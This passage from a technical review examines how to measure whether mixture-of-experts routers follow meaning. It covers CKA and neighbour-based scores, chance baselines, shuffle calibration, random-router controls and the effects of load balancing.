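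Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, used k = 10 to check a pattern they had found with CKA. They had measured how the similarity between a model's image and text representations changed from layer to layer, and neighbour overlap generally changed in the same way. Similarly, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found that overlap at k = 10, corrected for chance, ranked pairs of model families in the same order as a version of CKA corrected for small-sample bias. These checks show that a pattern doesn't depend on CKA alone, but not that it extends to fine distinctions, because overlap at k = 10 can also reflect broad groups when the dataset is small or has few items per topic.

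Two studies that varied k differ on how much it matters. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) used trustworthiness and continuity to test whether AI policies that achieve similar results also behave similarly. With n = 80 policies in one environment and n = 160 in another, both scores were stable at small and moderate k, and the conclusions held for any reasonable k. The scores collapsed near k = 53 and k = 106 respectively, an artefact of the formula, because the term 2n − 3k − 1 in its denominator reaches zero near those values.

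*Back into Plato's Cave* shows that a trend can appear or disappear depending on k. Huh and colleagues had reported that more capable language models agree better with vision models, using k = 10 and 1,024 image-caption pairs. With a million pairs, the trend disappeared at k = 10 but returned at k = n/100. So the trend is real, but it concerns broad categories. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the data, which can easily cover a whole topic. The same objection applies to Gröger and colleagues, who described the agreement they found as local but also used k = 10 on 1,024 pairs.

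### Choosing a range in advance

Given these results, a single k is hard to defend unless the research question specifies the scale. It is better to choose a range of values before calculating any scores, based on the number of inputs and the sizes of the topics. For 10,000 texts in 50 equal topics, a sensible range is 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 199, where 199 is the number of other texts on each topic. Spacing the values by roughly equal ratios includes enough small neighbourhoods, and the trustworthiness formula remains valid because every value is far below n/2. If the study needs a single main score, the researchers should also choose its k in advance so that they can't pick whichever value looks best.

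The dataset should stay fixed across all comparisons, with duplicates removed. For example, *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026), a study of astronomical images, looks for neighbours only within one held-out set of 3,277 objects and states the overlap expected by chance. If the dataset has to grow, the comparison can follow *Back into Plato's Cave*, which keeps scoring the same inputs and adds new ones only as possible neighbours, so any change in the score comes from the new candidates.

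Researchers should then report the whole curve, as *Self-motion as a structural prior* (2025) does for a combination of trustworthiness and continuity. For routing, it would help to also plot k/(t − 1), the overlap expected from a router that only recognised topics. In the example with 10,000 texts, this baseline is 0.05 at k = 10 and 0.50 at k = 100. An overlap of 0.30 at k = 10 would be strong evidence that routing follows the reference within topics, while an overlap of 0.55 at k = 100 would show little beyond what the topics already explain.

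## What score would unrelated representations get?

An overlap of k/(t − 1) is the baseline for a router that separates inputs by topic. A router whose choices were unrelated to the inputs' meaning would still score above 0 on every measure described so far, and about 0.5 on trustworthiness. These null baselines depend on the number of inputs, on k and, for CKA, on the widths of the matrices, so a score that is well above chance in one study can be no better than chance in another.

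### Chance levels for the neighbour scores

Suppose the routing lists have nothing to do with meaning. Each of the k places on an input's routing list then goes to a random one of the other n − 1 inputs, and k of those are its neighbours in meaning. On average, the share of places that match is

chance overlap = k / (n − 1)

Gröger and colleagues prove this for independent data without ties. The widths of the two matrices don't matter. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, the mean overlap expected by chance is 0.010, and if the inputs' scores were independent, its standard deviation would be about 0.001. An overlap of 0.02 would then be ten standard deviations above chance, even though routing would preserve only one neighbour in fifty.

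The chance score for label consistency is the share of the other inputs that carry the same label as a given input. With 10,000 texts split equally among 50 topics, this is 199/9,999, or about 0.02.

Trustworthiness takes slightly more work. If routing is unrelated to meaning, a routing neighbour's rank in the semantic reference is equally likely to be anything from 1 to n − 1. Ranks up to k cost nothing, and a higher rank r costs r − k, so the average penalty is

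(1 + 2 + … + (n − 1 − k)) / (n − 1) = (n − k)(n − k − 1) / (2(n − 1))

The average penalty in the worst case is (2n − 3k − 1)/2. Dividing one by the other and subtracting from 1 gives

chance trustworthiness = 1 − (n − k)(n − k − 1) / ((n − 1)(2n − 3k − 1))

For 1,000 inputs and k = 10, chance trustworthiness is 0.502. In large datasets it stays between 0.50 and 0.56 for every k below half the number of inputs, and continuity has the same baseline. A trustworthiness of 0.75 is therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect. Rescaling the score as (T − T₀)/(1 − T₀), where T is the score and T₀ is chance, sets chance to 0 and turns 0.75 into about 0.5 and 0.90 into about 0.8.

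### Why chance is higher for wide matrices in CKA

Linear CKA adds up the squared entries of XᵀY. When X and Y are unrelated, each entry is a sum of n products that are as often positive as negative. The products mostly cancel, leaving a sum typically around √n away from zero. Squaring makes these sums positive, so they accumulate across entries.

Take the simplest case, in which the data are isotropic: all columns are independent and have a variance of 1. There are d₁ · d₂ entries in XᵀY, and each contributes about n after squaring. In XᵀX, the d₁ diagonal entries contribute about n² each and the roughly d₁² others about n each, for a total of n · d₁ · (n + d₁). The same holds for YᵀY. Putting these into the formula for CKA gives

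chance CKA ≈ √( d₁ · d₂ / ((n + d₁)(n + d₂)) )

| Widths of the two matrices | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 50,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 and 64 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 7,168 and 896, as in Kimi K3 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

With 1,000 tokens, random noise with the same dimensions as Kimi K3's hidden states and logits would get a CKA of 0.64, which many readers would interpret as substantial agreement.

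Real representations are rarely isotropic, and this usually lowers the baseline. What matters is the effective number of components, which the participation ratio measures:

p = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

Here λ_i is again the variance that component i explains. The ratio equals d if all d components explain the same variance, and 1 if a single component explains everything. We can use it to calculate chance exactly for any two matrices. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input gets some other input's routing, and average CKA over all possible shuffles. The average Gram matrix of the shuffled Y has one value everywhere on its diagonal and another everywhere off it, and because the rows of a centred Gram matrix sum to zero, the algebra reduces to

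average CKA after shuffling = √(p_X · p_Y) / (n − 1)

If the hidden states have 2,048 columns but a participation ratio of only 20, and the logits have a participation ratio of 10, chance CKA at 1,000 inputs is 0.014 instead of 0.20. For the six baking and cycling sentences, both matrices have one effective dimension, so chance is 1/5, or 0.20. The routing's CKA of 0.28 after sentences c and d exchanged weights is therefore only just above chance.

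### Debiased CKA

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. K_ii is the squared length of input i's row, so K_ii · L_ii is positive for every input, whether or not the two representations are related. In wide, noisy representations, the diagonal entries grow in proportion to the width, while the off-diagonal entries grow only with its square root. Both Gram matrices therefore become nearly diagonal, which makes them similar to each other.

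Debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out. It starts from the uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero and replaces HSIC with

HSIC_u = [ A + B / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2C / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

A is the sum of K_ij · L_ij over all pairs of different inputs. B is the total of all entries in K multiplied by the total of all entries in L. C multiplies each input's row total in K by its row total in L and adds up the results. B and C do the centring without bringing the diagonal back in. The same estimator replaces HSIC in the denominator of CKA. Song and colleagues derived the estimator, and Kornblith and colleagues added it to CKA in an updated version of their 2019 paper. For unrelated data the score averages close to 0, so it can be slightly negative.

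In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. The formula for isotropic data predicts that ordinary CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the pictures did not change ordinary CKA for MEG recordings and lowered it only slightly for fMRI recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data, and only the fMRI recordings in their correct order produced a small positive score.

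Debiased CKA corrects for having few inputs but not for having few columns, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. They divided the electrodes in one region of a monkey's brain into two groups, which should represent the pictures identically on average. Debiased CKA between the groups was still well below 1, and it fell as they used fewer electrodes. In a routing layer, researchers can record every expert rather than a sample. But the number of columns still affects the score, so debiased CKA doesn't make a layer with 8 experts comparable to one with 64.

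### Calibration by shuffling

Formulas like these exist for only some scores, and they assume things about the data, such as the absence of ties. Gröger and colleagues propose a general method, which is to estimate chance by shuffling. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the score for the real pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix and calculate the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
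3. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5%.
4. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the real score is below τ.

If the real CKA is 0.35 and τ is 0.21, the calibrated score is 0.18. A perfect match still gets 1. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, divided by one plus the number of shuffles. In tests with artificial data, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

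They developed the method to deal with two distortions in comparisons between models. One is the width effect described above, which makes larger models look more alike because their representations have more columns. They also prove that, with a fixed number of inputs, ordinary CKA can approach 1 as the matrices get wider, whatever the true similarity, so the effect persists even when the representations are related.

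The other distortion comes from choosing the best layer. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which will be well above average even if all the scores are noise. OLMoE-1B-7B has 16 routers, so a study that reports only the router that best matches a sentence encoder is reporting the largest of 16 scores. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the largest would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean by luck alone. If the study also tried 12 layers of the encoder, it would have 192 scores, and the largest would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

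If a study reports its highest-scoring layer, the shuffled data must go through the same selection as the real data. Each shuffle must apply the same new order to every layer, and the study must keep the highest score from that shuffle. Comparing the real maximum with these shuffled maxima removes the advantage of having more layers to choose from, which calibrating each layer separately doesn't do.

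### What survived in the comparison of vision and language models

Gröger and colleagues used this method to re-examine Huh and colleagues' claim that models grow more alike as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. They then calculated how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

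| Score | Correlation with capability, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on global structure. The trend disappears entirely for debiased CKA, but linear CKA still shows a moderate correlation of 0.45, so "no systematic increase" is slightly too strong. Debiasing had already removed most of the width effect, so the trend that remained after it was probably due largely to the choice of layers. Debiasing does not correct for reporting only the best layer.

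Two later papers accept the calibration but dispute the conclusion. *Back into Plato's Cave* treats the "local" agreement that survived and the "global" agreement that vanished as measures of the same coarse overlap, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 can cover a whole topic. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in their use of distances as well as in scale, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Its own global score, which compares minimum spanning trees, still trended upward after the same calibration. Requiring distances to agree as well weakened the trend at both scales.

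The settings for that requirement are hard to interpret, though. Each shared neighbour has a weight of exp(−|log(D_X/D_Y)|/τ), where D_X and D_Y are the two rescaled distances and τ here is a tolerance. A difference of 1% reduces the weight to 0.37 in the moderate setting, and a difference of only 0.01% does so in the strict setting. Hardly any two separately trained networks could pass the strict test, so its result adds little. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a fall in calibrated CKA doesn't by itself show that agreement is only local.

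### Shuffle texts instead of tokens

A shuffle gives a valid baseline only if all the pairings it produces would be equally likely when routing and meaning are unrelated. This condition, called exchangeability, fails for tokens from the same text because they share a context, a format and a subject.

Suppose a study has 100 texts of 100 tokens each. The reference gives every token the embedding of its text, and the router sends all the tokens in a text the same way, for reasons unrelated to meaning. If both matrices have a participation ratio of 10, shuffling the 10,000 tokens individually gives a chance CKA of 0.001. But only the 100 texts are independent, so the correct chance level is 10/99, or 0.10. The router would therefore score about 0.10 and appear to beat chance by a factor of 100.

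Neighbour overlap has the same problem. In both matrices, each token's neighbours are other tokens from its own text. If both lists of ten neighbours are drawn at random from those 99 tokens, the expected overlap is 0.10, compared with 0.001 when tokens are shuffled individually.

The solution is to shuffle whole texts, so that all of one text's routing moves to another text. This requires texts of equal length. Alternatively, researchers can pool each text into one row before shuffling. Gröger and colleagues likewise say that grouped data need restricted shuffles. Paragraphs from one document, paraphrases of one sentence and prompts built from one template should also move as groups.

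A baseline made by shuffling whole texts doesn't correct for every artefact. If the same unusually long texts are hubs in both matrices, the shuffle moves the hubs in only one of them. The baseline then leaves out the overlap these shared hubs produce, so that overlap counts as real agreement.

### Beating chance is a low bar

In the study by Gröger and colleagues, all 204 pairs of models were significantly more similar than chance by both linear CKA and neighbour overlap. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles, so significance couldn't be used to distinguish the scores that kept their trend from those that lost it.

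The ratio to chance can be even more misleading. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports an overlap of 0.008 for a pool of 15 million images and captions. Chance in a pool that size is about 0.0000007, so the overlap is about 12,000 times chance. (The paper gives a ratio of about 800, which would fit a pool of one million.) Yet an overlap of 0.008 means that an image and its caption share, on average, less than a tenth of one neighbour out of ten.

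For routing, almost anything that affects both matrices will beat a full shuffle. If texts in French use different experts from texts in English, and the encoder also separates the languages, every score will be significant even if the router is blind to everything else. A more informative baseline keeps the obvious similarities in place and shuffles only what remains. The six sentences show the difference between shuffling all of them and shuffling only within baking and within cycling:

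| Score | Actual routing | Average after shuffling everything | Average after shuffling within topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Label consistency, k = 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Trustworthiness, k = 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Continuity, k = 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

There are 720 ways to assign the routing weights to the six sentences, and 34 of them give a linear CKA at least as high as the real one. The p-value is 0.047, so by the usual standard the routing is significantly related to meaning. But only 36 of the 720 assignments keep baking weights with baking sentences and cycling weights with cycling sentences, and 19 of those 36 score at least as high as the real routing, which gives a p-value of 0.53. Once we take the topics as given, the CKA of 0.93 is no evidence that the routing reflects meaning, and the neighbour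 scores are worse than chance.

Researchers can also shuffle only among texts of similar length, or only among texts in the same language or format, which keeps whatever agreement is due to that property. Each group needs enough texts, however, and grouping by several properties at once soon makes the groups very small.

### Matched inputs

When groups run out, it is better to design the inputs so that unwanted similarities can't raise the score. Olson and colleagues did this for spelling by comparing occurrences of the same word in different senses. A similar test for whole sentences could compare a sentence with a paraphrase that shares few of its words and with a third sentence that has nearly the same words but another meaning. For example, "The bank raised its rates" could go with "Borrowing from the lender now costs more" and "The bank raised its gates". The first sentence's routing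 should be closer to the paraphrase's if routing follows meaning, and closer to the third sentence's if it follows wording.

The three sentences should have the same number of tokens, because averages over longer texts are closer together. If the study compares single tokens, they should be at the same position, so that they all have the same amount of context. However, sentences written to fit these constraints may be unlike ordinary text, and a router could process them differently.

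### A random router on the same hidden states

None of these controls can show whether the router itself contributes anything. The hidden states already contain information about meaning, and Wang and colleagues found that trained routers produce similar logits for similar hidden states. The relevant comparison is with a router that reads the same hidden states but has random weights.

A router with random weights does surprisingly well. Suppose the entries of its weight matrix P are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The logits of two tokens then differ by P(h_i − h_j), a vector of E random entries, each with a typical size proportional to the distance between the hidden states. The squared distance between the logits is the sum of the squares of these entries, so their randomness partly averages out. This sum is proportional to the squared distance between the hidden states,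 with a typical relative error of √(2/E), which is 18% for 64 experts and 5% for 896. Errors of this size leave the gaps between topics intact but can easily reorder close neighbours.

We can also estimate CKA. If the hidden states have a CKA of c with the semantic reference and a participation ratio of p, then for large samples a random router's logits score about

c / √(1 + (p + 1)/E)

Chun and colleagues derive nearly the same factor for randomly sampled neurons. The table shows the share of the hidden states' CKA that a random router keeps.

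| Participation ratio of the hidden states | 8 experts | 64 experts | 896 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

If the hidden states have a CKA of 0.60 with a set of sentence embeddings and a participation ratio of 20, a random router with 64 experts would score about 0.52. A trained router that scored 0.50 would easily beat any shuffle, but its training would have added nothing to this score. The table also shows why a model with more experts can appear to route more semantically even if all its routers are random.

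Random routers serve as a statistical baseline, but they can also work in practice. *Self-Routing* (2026) mentions work by Fan, Messmer and Jaggi in which frozen or randomly initialised routers remained competitive in some models about as large as GPT-2. A model can therefore perform well without learning any particular routing.

The random router should match the trained one in everything except what it has learned. Each row of P should have the same length as the corresponding trained row, because longer rows tend to produce larger logits, which make the softmax weights more concentrated. Another option is to shuffle the numbers within each trained row, which preserves their distribution. If the study uses selected experts, the random router also needs a load-balancing bias, or it may send most tokens to a few experts. Researchers should repeat the calculation with many random routers and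 compare the trained router's score with the range of scores they produce.

The random-router control measures what the trained router's weights add to the final hidden states. Those hidden states may have adapted to that router during training, so the control can't show how the rest of the model would have organised meaning with a different one.

### Removing structure that the inputs share

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues point out that two photographs that are alike pixel by pixel will get similar representations in the early layers of almost any network, including a random one. They took two copies of an image network, added different strong noise to every parameter of each, and compared the first layers. CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between an intact network and a version of it with further training.

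Their correction calculates a third Gram matrix, K₀, from the raw inputs and subtracts as much of it as possible from each of the other two:

K′ = K − αK₀, where α = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩

They do the same for L, adjust both results so that they are valid Gram matrices, and calculate CKA from those. The random pair's score fell from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher, as it should. This demonstration used only 20 images and ordinary CKA, so small-sample bias may account for part of the 0.99. A larger test on the CIFAR-10 test images is more convincing. It measured how often pairs of trained networks were significantly more similar than pairs of random ones. Averaged over the networks' blocks, the share was 24% with ordinary CKA and 50% with the correction.

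Gröger and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They also passed the same inputs through unrelated random networks, and their calibrated CKA stayed at zero, probably because their inputs were random numbers, which have no groups or dominant directions to pass on. Photographs and texts do have such structure, and shuffling destroys it along with everything else the representations share. Calibration by shuffling therefore can't replace Cui and colleagues' correction when the inputs are real data.

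For routing, K₀ could record how many words two texts share, so any agreement left after subtracting it would not be a simple effect of vocabulary. K₀ could also record topics. In the baking and cycling example, subtracting a K₀ that contains only the two topics lowers the similarity between the Gram matrices from 0.93 to 0.02, without the technical adjustment. The shuffle within topics leads to the same conclusion.

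The correction can remove too much, because texts with similar meanings use similar words, and subtracting shared vocabulary also subtracts some of the meaning. It can also remove too little, because it assumes that the effect of the inputs is linear. It is best to report the corrected score next to the uncorrected one.

### The same models on different data

Scores also change with the dataset, because the inputs have a structure of their own. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, calculated linear CKA between 64 vision models on 23 datasets. Scores varied little across datasets for pairs of models with a very high or very low average, and varied most for pairs in the middle. Some of this is inevitable, because a score that averages 0.95 has little room to vary. Still, a moderate CKA on one dataset does little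 to predict the CKA on another.

Even the ranking of pairs didn't always carry over. It was more consistent for models trained on unlabelled images than for those trained on labelled or captioned images. The models' architecture and size made little difference. None of these models was a router, but there is no obvious reason why routing should be more stable. The six sentences are an extreme case, with a linear CKA of 0.93 for all six and 0.0005 for the baking sentences alone, where chance is 0.50.

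A collection of code, French novels and medical abstracts will give almost any router a high score, while news articles about one election are a much harder test. Studies should use at least one dataset of each kind and report the shuffled and random-router baselines separately for each, because both baselines change with the data.

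## How closely does routing follow the model's hidden states?

A router with random weights can score almost as well as a trained one because both apply a linear map to the same hidden states, which guarantees some agreement between routing and hidden states. Training determines which parts of the hidden state the router responds to, and these can be quite different from the parts that most affect a similarity score.

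### Close hidden states get close logits

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick state the guarantee as a bound. Let h_i and h_j be the hidden states of two tokens, g_i and g_j their router logits, and s_max the largest factor by which the router matrix P stretches any vector. Then

‖g_i − g_j‖ = ‖P(h_i − h_j)‖ ≤ s_max · ‖h_i − h_j‖

If s_max is 0.5 and two hidden states are 2 apart, their logits are at most 1 apart. The three researchers also derive a tighter bound for hidden states that vary mostly along a limited number of directions. It uses the largest stretch along those directions and adds a term for the remaining variation. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 1,200 of the 2,048 directions accounted for almost all the variation. The tighter bound made little difference, because the trained router was already aligned with the directions of high variance.

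They then compared distances in five trained models, using tokens from 16 sequences of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They plotted the distance between two tokens' hidden states against the distance between their logits, and found that tokens with close hidden states also had close logits. This is unsurprising, because no pair could have violated the bound. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, the logit distances were far below both versions of the bound, so the bound is a poor guide to where a typical pair will fall.

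Close logits also don't guarantee the same experts. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that the selection stays the same if every logit changes by less than half of γ, the gap between the last selected expert's logit and the next one. They apply this to errors in predicted routing, but the argument also works for two tokens. An expert's logit can differ between them by at most the length of its row in P times the distance between the hidden states. Two tokens are therefore certain to share all their experts if

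‖h_i − h_j‖ < γ / (2 · length of the longest row of P)

If the longest row has length 0.5, a token with a gap of 0.4 shares its experts with every token less than 0.4 away. With a gap of 0.01, this is guaranteed only for tokens less than 0.01 away.

An experiment that removed the learned router gives stronger evidence that routing follows the hidden states. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, point out that when a token contributes to training an expert's row in P, it moves that row along the token's hidden state. Over time, the row comes to resemble a summary of the tokens that the expert has received. They tested this by giving each expert a running average of its tokens' hidden states and sending every token to the experts with the most similar averages. In a model with about a billion parameters, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly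 a model predicts text, by only 2.6%. The increase was larger on rare words and on tokens close to the selection cutoff. Simple clustering of hidden states can thus replace a learned router with little overall loss in prediction quality, although the model trained with this router from the start, so its hidden states may have adapted to being clustered.

### Distant hidden states can share a route

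The bound limits how far apart two tokens' logits can be, but not how close. OLMoE-1B-7B's router turns 2,048 numbers into 64 logits, so at least 1,984 dimensions of the hidden state have no effect on any logit. Two tokens can be arbitrarily far apart in those dimensions and still be routed identically.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found signs of this when they compared whole texts, 100 general and 100 mathematical. For each text, they scaled every token's hidden state to unit length and averaged the results. They also calculated how often the text used each expert. In all the models, texts with similar average hidden states used similar experts. In some models, however, the plot of one similarity against the other was a triangle, because texts with dissimilar hidden states sometimes used similar experts too.

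The paper's abstract describes similar hidden states as "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert usage. The triangle supports "sufficient" but not "necessary", because texts with dissimilar hidden states often used similar experts. A router that only distinguished mathematics from everything else could also produce much of the overall correlation, because 10,000 of the 19,900 pairs of texts combine a general text with a mathematical one, and these pairs had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection.

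In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) split each hidden state into a visible part, which lies in the space spanned by the rows of P, and a blind part orthogonal to it, which cannot affect the router logits. In six models, the blind part held most of the information about a token's language, identity and position. They also clustered tokens from gpt-oss-20b across nine middle layers, separately for each part and for the complete hidden state, and looked at ten tokens per cluster. Clusters based on complete hidden states contained 1.4 different tokens on average, so they were mostly repetitions of one word or word fragment, while clusters based on the visible part contained 4.3. A token's nearest neighbours by hidden state are thus often copies of the same token, whereas the router also groups it with other tokens.

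Lasy and colleagues reached a compatible result by examining individual experts. They sorted their descriptions of internal features into about 50 clusters by meaning. The 20 features that best predicted an expert's use fell into 11.3 clusters on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. The average would be 1 if each expert covered one coherent domain and about 16.6 if features were assigned at random. Experts therefore have some thematic coherence, but unrelated subjects regularly share an expert. They suggest that this sharing is efficient because subjects that rarely occur together can use the same expert without interfering with each other.

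If many different hidden states lead to the same route, trustworthiness should be lower than continuity when hidden states are the reference. This is an inference from the results of Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, who didn't calculate either score. An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose 1,000 tokens have hidden states with two coordinates. The first separates the tokens into two groups of 500 and accounts for 90% of the variance. The second spreads the tokens of each group evenly along a line, and the router uses only this coordinate.

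| Score, with hidden states as the reference | Value |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.11 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.50 |
| Trustworthiness, k = 10 | 0.75 |
| Continuity, k = 10 | 0.997 |

About five of each token's ten nearest neighbours in routing come from the wrong group. They rank around 500th by hidden state, so the trustworthiness penalties are large. They also displace five true neighbours from the top ten, but these drop only to around 11th to 20th place in routing, so continuity barely falls.

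A linear router keeps close hidden states close in the logits whether or not it has learned anything, so high continuity with hidden states is weak evidence of learning. Trustworthiness is more informative because the architecture doesn't prevent distant hidden states from sharing a route. When the reference is sentence embeddings or labels, linearity guarantees neither score, because texts with similar meanings can have very different hidden states.

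### Load balancing and directions that all tokens share

Hidden states in the same layer often have a large component in common. If the router responded to it, every token would favour the same experts, which is exactly what load balancing is supposed to prevent. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick work out what a balancing loss does about this in a simple model, where each hidden state is

h_i = μ + ξ_i

Here μ is the shared part, and the individual parts ξ_i average to zero. Their simplified loss is the squared distance between the experts' average softmax weights and perfectly equal weights of 1/E. When the logits are small, the softmax is nearly linear:

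weight of expert e ≈ 1/E + (g_e − average logit) / E

Averaging this over all tokens cancels the individual parts and leaves only the effect of μ. If a_e is the amount that μ adds to expert e's logit and ā is the average of these amounts over the experts, then

loss ≈ (1/E²) · Σ (a_e − ā)², summed over all experts

The loss reaches zero when μ adds the same amount to every logit, because μ then has no effect on the route. Suppose there are four experts and μ adds 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2 to their logits. Their average weights are then about 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and the loss pushes the router to remove the difference. Real routers also have to help the model predict text, so the three researchers expect training to shrink the effect of shared directions without eliminating it.

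The evidence from trained models is mixed. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick saw this suppression in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Moonlight and Trinity Mini. The first two models were trained with a balancing loss and the other two without one, which fits the theory. However, the two pairs also used different training algorithms, AdamW and the newer Muon, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss. The measure also records how strongly the selected experts' rows respond to a direction without subtracting the average response of all experts. A router that gave every expert the same large response to μ would therefore satisfy the theory perfectly but show no suppression.

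In a more controlled comparison, Ahrac and colleagues trained two models from the same starting weights, one with a balancing loss and the other with a bias for each expert. After every training step, the bias went down by a fixed amount if the expert had received too many tokens and up by the same amount if it had received too few. The average cosine similarity between rows of the router matrix was 0.57–0.63 with the loss and 0.13–0.32 with the biases, depending on the layer. Rows with a large common component add similar amounts to every logit, as the theory predicts for μ.

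But the balancing loss may not be the cause, because the same run also included a z-loss, a penalty on large logits. For any given token, the z-loss pushes all the rows in the same direction. The balancing loss raises some logits and lowers others by amounts that sum to zero, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax. In plain gradient descent, the balancing loss would therefore leave the average row unchanged. But AdamW rescales the update to each weight separately, so the balancing loss can still change the average row, and the experiment doesn't show how much each loss contributed.

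When biases balance the load across experts, the router can still respond to a direction its inputs share while the biases cancel the effect. Hernanz observed this in small language models. When Muon trained everything except the embeddings and output layer, the inputs to the first router had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4, compared with about 0.07 under AdamW. Their shared direction favoured certain experts, and during the hundreds of steps the biases took to compensate, the busiest expert received four to seven times its fair share of tokens. Subtracting the average input before the router removed this overload and barely changed the model's loss over the first 3,000 steps.

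This result applies particularly to the first MoE layer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick report in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* that Muon generally keeps expert use more even. They also show that expert use can be uneven before training starts, because even a random router sends most tokens to the same experts if the hidden states are all alike.

A component that is identical in every input adds a fixed amount to each expert's logits, so it doesn't change linear CKA or Euclidean neighbours. But it does affect which experts are selected, unless the biases fully compensate for it.

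Load balancing is a bigger problem for semantic structure when the balancing loss is calculated over a small group of texts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Demons in the Detail* that many training programs calculate the loss separately for each such group, and the texts in a group often come from a single domain. If they are all code, the features that distinguish code from other text are part of the shared component μ, and the loss pushes the router to ignore them. In their experiments, models balanced this way used nearly the same experts for code, mathematics and literature, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 in any of these domains. When they calculated expert use over the whole batch, many experts exceeded 0.20 on mathematics.

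A control experiment suggests that the variety of the texts matters more than their number. Qiu and colleagues balanced over random samples from the whole batch, each with as many tokens as one of the original small groups. Average perplexity was 8.041, compared with 8.038 for the whole batch and 8.167 for the original groups. The control compared the quality of the models' predictions rather than their specialisation, so it supports the explanation only indirectly. If the explanation is right, a router can have a low CKA with topic labels even when its hidden states separate the topics clearly.

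*Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (Omi, Sen and Farhadi, 2025) argues that standard balancing sends similar tokens to different experts during training. It replaces standard balancing with a loss that pushes the router's rows to be orthogonal and equal in length, on the grounds that such matrices preserve angles. Models trained this way reached the same loss with about 36% fewer training tokens. But a router with 32 experts and hidden states of 1,536 numbers can preserve angles only within the 32 dimensions it reads, so tokens that differ only in other dimensions can get the same route. Faster training also doesn't show that similar tokens share experts more often, which neighbour overlap or continuity could test directly.

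### Small directions can decide the route

Labzin and colleagues tested whether the directions in which hidden states vary most are also the ones that determine routing. They first subtracted the average row from every row of the router matrix, which removes shifts that affect all logits equally. With E experts, this leaves at most E − 1 independent directions, the only ones that can change how experts rank against one another. They compared these with the same number of principal components of the hidden states. For each set of directions, they trained a linear decoder of the same size to reconstruct the logits, then counted how many of the router's selected experts each decoder recovered on new text.

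| Model | Experts active | Dimensions kept | Experts recovered, router directions | Experts recovered, principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 8 of 32 | 31 | 0.999 | 0.798 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 63 | 0.998 | 0.669 |
| Phi-tiny-MoE | 2 of 16 | 15 | 0.989 | 0.405 |
| IBM shared-expert model | 6 of 62 | 61 | 0.998 | 0.589 |

The near-perfect results for the router directions are guaranteed by construction, apart from small errors in training the decoder, so the results for principal components are more informative. In OLMoE, the 63 largest components recovered about two thirds of the selected experts, compared with an eighth for guessing. These components therefore contain a lot of information about routing, but about a third of the selections depended on something else. The test used a single collection of Wikipedia text, and a non-linear decoder might have recovered more.

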